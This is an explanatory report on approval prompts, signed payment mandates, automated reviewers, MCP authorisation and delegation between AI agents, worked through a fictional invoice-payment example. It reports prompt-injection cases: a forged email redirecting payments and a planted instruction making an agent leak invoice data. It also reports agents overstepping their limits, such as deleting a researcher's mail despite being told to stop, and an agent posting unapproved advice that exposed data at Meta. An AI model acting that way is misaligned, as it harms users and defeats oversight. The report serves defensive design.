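Asking Ana to approve each payment prevents harmful ones only if four conditions hold. She has to see the exact payment. She has to understand its effect, for example that the money would go to an account Birch has never used. She needs the time to check and the standing to refuse, which she lacks if her manager expects every invoice to go out within the hour. The system must also carry out only what she approved. Her approval will appear in the log even if one of these conditions is missing.

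Software also has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Approving a task and approving a payment

Suppose the orchestrator asks Ana, "May I pay this month's invoices?" and she clicks yes. Alternatively, suppose the bank shows her one payment of €420 to Birch Ltd, account ending in 8603, on 7 October. The table assumes no other check is in place.

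| What happens next | Ana approved "pay the invoices" | Ana approved the exact payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €420 to Birch's account | Paid | Paid |
| A forged email changes the account | Paid to the stranger | Stopped until Ana answers a new request |
| The sum rises to €490 | Paid | Stopped until Ana answers a new request |
| The connection fails and the agent tries again | Perhaps paid twice | Paid once |
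| Another invoice arrives on 8 October | Paid | Ana gets a new request |
| The invoice was false from the start | Paid | Paid, unless Ana notices |

Any change after approval has to trigger a new request, because Ana approved specific values and the software can't determine which others she would accept. Even letting the agent lower the amount is risky, because a part payment leaves Birch's invoice open and the agent may later pay the full sum as well.

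One way to detect changes is to compute a fingerprint of everything Ana saw:

h = H(payee, account, amount, currency, date, invoice number, expiry time, serial number).

H is a hash function, so changing any input almost certainly changes its output. The bank stores h when Ana approves. Before paying, it recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make, and refuses to pay if the two values differ.

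The fingerprint also has to cover the contents of any file involved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent can edit the script after approval, the same command may do something else.

An approval should also expire, because the facts behind it can change while the approved details stay the same. Birch may withdraw the invoice, or Ana may move to another job. In the design Biometric Update describes, a separate service reads the approved details from a stored record, never from the agent, and checks that the approver still has the authority to approve. Each record can be used only once. If an identical request arrives because the first reply got lost, the system returns the original result without repeating the action.

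Ana should give her approval through something the agents can't operate, which rules out a code sent to the mailbox the reader agent reads. Biometric Update suggests a passkey or a biometric check for riskier requests. A passkey is a private key stored on a device such as a phone, which uses the key only after the owner unlocks the device. The payment details shown on the phone should come from the bank, because an agent that writes its own approval request can mislead the person who reads it.

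### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate records the approval in a document that others can check. Ana's phone signs the payee, account, amount, date, expiry time and serial number with a private key. The payment agent sends the mandate to the bank, which verifies the signature with Ana's public key. The agent can't change a value without invalidating the signature, and it can't create another mandate without the phone. The token for Birch in the earlier example had similar fields, but the authorisation server signed it at the orchestrator's request, so Ana never had to see them.

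Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases by agents. A shopper who is present signs a cart mandate, which approves one exact purchase by fixing the goods and the price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, with conditions such as a maximum price. The intent mandate is closer to Ana's original grant, because the agent still chooses the purchase within those conditions.

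A signature proves that Ana's key approved certain values, but not that she checked them. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. A mandate helps Ana do this after the payment because it shows exactly what she agreed to.

### Seeing an action without understanding it

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that looks harmless even with every detail visible. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

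The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of them, and half of those decisions involved a request that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
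| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Exact details helped, but reviewers who had only those details still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. The benefit of the one-sentence statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log.

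For Birch, the corresponding statement might be "This account number comes from an email received today and differs from the one you paid in September". This gives Ana something to check, but she may not read it on her fortieth request of the day.

### How people answer repeated requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, says that developers approve these requests without reading them, but an approval rate can't show that. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a reviewer refuses a share d of those and nothing else. The approval rate is then

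1 − 0.01 × d.

If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and a reviewer who catches only 5% of the harmful ones approves 99.95%. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many each one catches.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

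These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be at work. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. It doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have differed from the others in other ways.

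Under the decision rule from the previous section, such a decline makes asking for approval less valuable. If an action has an expected loss of €100 and the reviewer has a 0.5 chance of noticing an error, asking is worth €50. That value falls to €17 at a chance of 0.17, €5 at 0.05, and €1 at 0.01. If each request costs €2, asking is no longer worthwhile at 0.01.

Developers describe their own checking more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so an average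 detection rate across all requests may understate how well people check the serious ones.

But people are poor judges of how well they have checked an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly faulty. When they missed the subtle faults, they were often still highly confident.

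Some people stop answering requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. SEAgent's "always allow" option can turn a habit of approving requests into a permanent exception, which makes any effect of fatigue permanent too.

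Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Ana refuses a payment of €620 and the system records only that refusal, the orchestrator can then request two payments of €310.

### Fewer requests, or larger ones

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to stop asking about actions that can't do much harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Claude Code can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, and the user gets a request only when the agent tries to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut requests by 84%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company now argues for fixed limits like these over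 relying solely on permission requests or safeguards in the model.

A sandbox would help Ana less. The reader agent could sort and compare invoices inside one without asking her, but every payment has to take effect outside it.

Yan found that people don't necessarily make better decisions when they are asked to approve fewer actions. In the study, 113 people who don't work in software each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, an automated reviewer settled some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

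| Design | Requests per person | Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated reviewer refers some | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who set their own rules got far fewer requests than the first group but blocked fewer excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant acted. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group approved more. Not every such approval was a mistake, since one excessive action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would welcome. Approvals for reading private messages (35% to 74%, depending on the group)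 are more worrying.

Another option is to group requests. Ana could review all of October's invoices in one list, where a duplicate or an unusual sum is easier to spot than in separate messages. Her approval should still apply only to the exact details on each line, so if Birch's account number changes, that payment waits while the others go ahead. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though they may reject many because they want a different result, not because they see a danger. People may also skim a long list, so the company should put new accounts and changed amounts at the top.

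### Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic made this mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to an earlier Anthropic article, reading files and editing project files need no review. For most other actions, the second model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with more reasoning.

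The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. But this also prevents the reviewer from tracing where a value came from. In Ana's system, it would receive her request and a payment to Birch, but not the email that supplied the account number.

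Anthropic also runs the reviewer when one agent assigns work to another. Inside the sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised and a check only there would be too late. A second check covers the sub-agent's actions when it reports back, but this one only adds a warning.

| Test of the automated reviewer | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
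| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks written with Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The 17% corresponds to about 9 actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, the reviewer took a user's general request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history of the code.

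Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these actions never reached the reviewer because the agent made the change by editing a project file. The tasks were designed to be hard, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but the result shows that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions skip review.

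When one model reviews another, both may share a blind spot or fall for the same trick. Pik accepts that a model reviewer is better than a tired person but wants fixed controls as well, because a model's judgement is never certain. Withholding the agent's text from the reviewer partly addresses the problem, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent doesn't reach the reviewer directly. It doesn't help if both models misread what the user meant.

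Some automated checks don't use a model. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracks which data went into each file and blocks an action if the result would break the user's instructions. In attacked runs with one small model, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. The program needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts were missing, the agent completed only 77% of the harmless tasks.

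Adding a human reviewer to an automated one may help little if the person is already tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its results if people check a few serious requests more carefully than the testers checked one request among dozens. Auto mode also leaves some decisions to people. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around a refusal.

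### When the person becomes the deputy

An agent can also get a person to carry out the action. In March 2026, The Information reported such a case at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who had asked the question then followed the advice. For about two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not entitled to see.

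Meta confirmed the incident, which it had rated Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said that "no user data was mishandled". It disputed how much the agent was to blame. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, a spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question, the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and other checks would have prevented the exposure. Privacy Guides adds that other security issues reportedly contributed to the incident's severity.

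Meta's description fits a confused deputy problem in which the deputy is a person. Acting on the agent's advice, the employee, not the agent, changed who could see the data, and the systems involved received a valid request from an authorised member of staff. Restricting the agent's tools further would have prevented this only if the agent had also lost the ability to post. An approval step before posting might have helped, but only if the engineer had recognised that the advice was wrong.

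The same could happen with Birch. Suppose the payment agent can pay only accounts on the supplier list, which Ana can edit. The forged email misleads the orchestrator, which tells Ana that Birch has changed banks and that she should update its entry. She logs in with her own passkey and makes the change. Every later payment to the stranger passes the check, including ones that an automated reviewer or a narrow token would otherwise have stopped.

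The system never sent Ana an approval request because it treated her as the one acting. Controls on the agents don't apply to her, so the supplier list needs its own controls. The company could require a second employee to call the supplier to confirm any new account, even if Ana thought of the change herself.

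## What do agent frameworks enforce today, within and across organisations?

Ana's company would itself have to add most of the controls described so far. It would probably build its agents on a framework, a software library that runs the model, calls the tools and passes messages between agents. A framework could automatically narrow permissions at every handover, but the common ones leave this to the developers who use them.

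### Four systems compared

In their August 2026 paper on their broker, Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They checked whether the default settings stop the four threats they had used to test the broker, which include confused deputies and stolen tokens, and rated each system against eight requirements.

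| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Each handover can only narrow permissions | No | No |
| A token works only for its holder | No | Partly |
| Tokens expire soon | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly, or no |
| Withdrawing a permission takes effect promptly | No | Partly, or no |
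| Tamper-evident records link each action to a chain of delegation | No | No, or partly |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The three frameworks met none of the requirements and stopped none of the threats. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other threats.

The evidence for these ratings varies. The researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and LangGraph did not block the script's forbidden tool calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen they only read the code that runs tools, and for MCP they only read the specification. They rated MCP in two tables, and the ratings for keys, withdrawal and records differ between them, so those three rows above each have two answers.

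According to Dantuluri and Sundi, none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, and the developer is responsible for restricting the agents. A company can therefore use any of them if it puts a policy enforcement point in front of its bank. The comparison shows only what happens if the company adds nothing, and doesn't measure how much work it takes to add the enforcement point.

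Dantuluri and Sundi's employer sells such controls and benefits if companies see the gap as serious, but anyone can check the frameworks' code. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, who found that LangGraph and two other toolkits do not by default check the values in a tool call, such as a payee and an amount, before running it.

### What MCP's authorisation rules provide

MCP's current version came out on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, so MCP's rules affect many agents.

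Suppose Ana's bank offers payments through an MCP server, a program that makes tools available to agents. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the payment agent would get access as follows.

1. The agent's host contacts the bank's server without a token. The server refuses and tells the host where to find the authorisation server.
2. The host opens the authorisation server's page in Ana's browser and specifies that it wants a token for the bank's server.
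3. Ana approves, and the host receives the token.
4. The host attaches the token to every request. The bank's server checks that the token is valid and meant for this server.

The bank's MCP server will therefore reject a token issued for the mail server. Ordinary software checks the token, so a misled model can't bypass the check. If the bank's server needs another service to complete the payment, it must use a separate token for that service rather than forward the one it received.

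Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its authorisation rules apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server on the user's computer usually takes its credentials from the settings of the program that started it. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server runs with the same privileges as the program that uses it, unless someone restricts it.

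The rating of "yes" for short lifetimes is also generous. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends but does not require that authorisation servers issue short-lived tokens, and it sets no maximum lifetime. The tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at its intended server until it expires.

Many MCP servers don't follow the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

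### What MCP lacks for chains of agents

The specification describes a client that uses a server on behalf of a user. It has no separate role for an orchestrator that passes part of its task to another agent. If Ana's orchestrator gives the payment agent its own token, the bank's server will accept it, because the token is valid and meant for that server. The core rules don't require a narrower token for the payment agent or a record that the orchestrator passed on the task.

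Permissions can also grow during a task. If a client lacks a scope it needs, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes required. The client should then ask for a new token that covers these as well as the scopes it requested before. If Sₙ is the set it has requested so far and Cₙ is the set the server now requires, the next request is for

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Cₙ.

This spares Ana from approving the same scope twice, and the authorisation server can still refuse. But it adds to an agent's permissions each time the agent needs a new one, unlike the intersection rule for delegation, which reduces permissions at each handover. A payment agent that first looks up old payments and then makes a new one ends up with a token for both, and if it passes that token on, the receiver can do both too.

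When a Model Context Protocol server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol's guidance, that list should contain only basic scopes. The guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

The guidance's section on confused deputies covers a narrower problem than the forged Birch email. Some MCP servers connect many different clients to an outside service under a single client identity. Once Ana has approved that identity, the outside service may skip the consent page for later requests. An attacker can then register a client with the MCP server and send Ana a link. When she clicks it, the attacker receives a code that gives access in her name. To prevent this, the MCP server must get Ana's consent separately for each client.

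That stops an attacker from obtaining Ana's access, but it doesn't stop a payment agent that obtained its access properly from sending money to a stranger's account. The bank's server still has to check the payee by other means. More generally, *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security software vendor Tigera, says that agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the specification.

The July revision was not meant to change this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the revision's six changes to authorisation as clarifications of established practice. For example, clients must now check which authorisation server a response came from if the response includes that information. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that an optional extension released in June lets a company's own login service approve access to MCP servers, so employees don't have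 to approve each one.

### What a coding agent's helpers inherit

Claude Code can start sub-agents for parts of a task. According to Anthropic, each built-in sub-agent inherits the permissions of the conversation that started it and has further tool limits that depend on its type.

| Sub-agent | Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Research before a change | Reading only |
| General-purpose | Research and changes | Every tool available to sub-agents |
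| Defined by the developer | Whatever the developer chooses | Those the developer lists, or every tool available to sub-agents if there is no list |

The last row comes from Anthropic's reference for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes the reference. If Ana's company used this kit and forgot to list the reader agent's tools, the reader could receive the bank tool along with the mail tool, even though its name and instructions would still describe it as a reader.

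The tool list determines which tools a sub-agent can call. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes permission rules that automatically allow or deny calls, and a function that the developer can write to decide the remaining cases while the agent runs. That function could compare a payment with the supplier list or send the payment to Ana.

According to Dak Dev's *Agents*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, a parent conversation that runs with permission checks switched off passes this setting to its sub-agents, and their own settings can't override it. If the guide is right, a strict setting on the payment agent would give no protection when someone had started the orchestrator without checks. The guide also describes a safer rule for background sub-agents, in which the user approves their permissions before they start and the software automatically refuses anything else.

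Claude Code also keeps each sub-agent's conversation separate. The parent normally receives only the sub-agent's final message, so it doesn't have to read every file the sub-agent opened. This keeps most of Ana's mail out of the orchestrator's context, but the final message can still contain the false account number.

### Withdrawing a permission during a task

A permission may change after an agent has started work. Reid and colleagues, in their framework for the Australian government, give the example of a buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

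Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority before every privileged action. With tokens, how quickly a withdrawal of permission takes effect depends on who checks. If the bank checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it can't know that Ana has withdrawn her permission, and the Birch token from the earlier example could be used for up to ten more minutes. Ana's grant to the orchestrator lasts eight hours, but the orchestrator must request each new token from the authorisation server, which can refuse as soon as she withdraws permission.

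Programs running long tasks often use refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. MCP allows authorisation servers to issue refresh tokens but doesn't require it. A company that withdraws an agent's permission has to cancel the refresh token too, or the agent can keep replacing expired access tokens with new ones.

None of the standards and token formats that Dantuluri and Sundi compared fully provides quick withdrawal of permissions, though several provide part of it. For instance, an authorisation server may cancel a token, but notice of the cancellation still has to reach every service that accepts it.

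### Agents that outlive their supervisor

If an employee stops an orchestrator that is behaving strangely, the payment agent, which runs as a separate program, may carry on with the tasks it has already received, with nobody reading its reports. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass on a shutdown signal to every sub-agent it started, and that each agent also have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

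They also recommend limits on how many sub-agents can run and how much they can use. According to Kelly, Anthropic's kit by default allows three levels of sub-agents and 20 running at once, with no limit on spending. Such caps reduce the harm that forgotten agents can do, but don't stop those agents from running.

Cancelling credentials is a useful second measure because it works without the agent's cooperation. A payment agent that never receives the shutdown signal still can't pay if the bank refuses its token. Neither measure undoes a payment that the bank has already accepted. Before anyone restarts the task, the company has to find out from the bank which invoices the agent paid, or it may pay Birch twice.

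### Records that show who authorised a payment

An investigator who looks into a wrong payment has to find out which agent caused it and who gave that agent the authority. Reid and colleagues point out that the evidence of which agent caused it may be split across several agents' records, and that sometimes no single step was decisive. For example, the reader agent may have reported a doubtful account number with a warning, the orchestrator may have shortened the report, and the payment agent may have followed its instructions correctly.

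Nobody can answer the second question if agents share a credential, or if an agent works for several people without a record of whom each task was for. Reid and colleagues advise giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. An agent also should not borrow its user's credentials.

For the Birch payment, a usable record could consist of the following entries.

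| Entry | Kept by | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's grant and its limits | Authorisation server | Who authorised payments, and of what kind |
| The email the reader opened and the report it produced | Reader agent's host | Where the account number came from |
| The task sent to the payment agent | Orchestrator's host | Which agent requested the payment |
| The token "payment-0731" and its chain of actors | Authorisation server | On whose behalf the agent acted |
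| The payee, the amount and the result | Bank | What happened to the money |

Every log entry for a task needs the same task number, or the investigator has to guess which entries belong together. Software should write the entries, and no agent should be able to change them. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens also helps keep records accurate, because a service that receives a forwarded token may record the wrong source for the request.

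A company can test its records before it needs them. Reid and colleagues suggest picking some finished tasks and asking reviewers to work out what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If the reviewers can't trace an ordinary payment to Ana's request, they are unlikely to trace a fraudulent one. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what the person had delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

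### When the agents belong to different organisations

Suppose Birch now has its own agent that sends invoices and answers questions about them. Ana's company can't configure this agent, read its logs or shut it down. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much common control there is.

| Task | One company runs every agent | Companies share a marketplace with agreed rules | No shared rules |
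|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a faulty agent | The company stops it | Its owner stops it, or the marketplace suspends it | The company can only refuse to deal with it |
| Find out who is behind a request | Check the company's own records | Check a shared identity service, if there is one | Often impossible |
| Reconstruct what happened | Combine the company's logs | Combine logs from each participant | Use one side's logs |
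| Reverse an agreement | Usually an internal decision | Use a cancellation period or dispute process | Depends on the other side or the courts |

Organisations also differ in their rules and vocabulary. Birch's agent may mark an invoice as "authorised" when Birch's accounts department has approved sending it, but Ana's orchestrator could read the word as approval to pay. A fixed message format doesn't prevent this misunderstanding, because both sides use the field correctly by their own rules. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on the meaning of such words, and that both agents restate the terms of a deal in a fixed form before it becomes binding.

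The original user is also hard to verify. Suppose Birch's agent reports that Birch's finance director has approved a new bank account. A digital signature could prove that the message came from Birch's agent, but not that the director had approved anything, because the agent may have acted on a forged email. Even a token from Birch's authorisation server that names the director is only as reliable as Birch's procedures, which Ana's company can't inspect.

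The same limit applies to shared logs. Each company can sign the record of what its agents did, so that it can't quietly change the record later. As Reid and colleagues note, signing commits the company to its account without proving the account true.

On the open internet, even the number of parties may be unclear. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but that security researchers could connect them to only about 17,000 people. A company that trusts an unknown supplier because many agents recommend it may be relying on one person who controls them all. Technical standards for portable digital identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues such identities to agents. Revoking an identity is also difficult, because everyone who might check it has to be told. Existing systems therefore make identities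 expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that works for weeks.

Payment networks show that a shared set of rules can solve part of the problem. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 for some bank cards. When an agent authorised by the cardholder makes a purchase, the merchant and the banks involved can each tell that an agent made it. This works because they all belong to a network that already has rules and a way to resolve disputes.

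If Ana's orchestrator sends a customer's details to Birch's agent, the customer's consent and any duty of confidentiality don't automatically go with them, and Ana's company can't take the details back. One remedy is to let the agent work with placeholders. Separate software then fills in only the real values that the recipient is entitled to receive.

### Published standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the standards that MCP relies on, and the OpenID Foundation publishes OpenID Connect, which applications use to confirm who a person is. Developers can build on the fixed text of a published standard, whereas a draft may change or never become a standard.

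| Work | Status | What it offers agents |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange, mutual TLS, DPoP and structured permissions | Published IETF standards | Narrower tokens, tied to their holders |
| Resource Indicators | Published IETF standard | A way to request a token for a particular server |
| OpenID Connect | Published OpenID Foundation standard | Proof of which person logged in |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Published specification, with authorisation optional | Rules for tokens between a client and a server |
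| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft | The basis of MCP's authorisation rules |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | IETF draft | A way for a client to identify itself to a server it has never used |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Individual draft | A consistent record of the agents in a chain |
| NIST's paper on agent identity | Draft for comment | Questions for a future project |

MCP's published rules require authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Model Context Protocol cites version 13 of the draft in most places and version 14 in one, while Dantuluri and Sundi cite version 15. The differences may be small, but two companies that both follow MCP could build on different versions.

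No standard yet combines the published parts for delegation between agents, so Ana's company and Birch could each build a sound system from those parts and still be unable to accept each other's tokens. Reid and colleagues expect similar problems if the large vendors of agent software adopt different standards, or implement the same ones differently. They also note that no institution has yet taken responsibility for making the vendors' identity systems work together.
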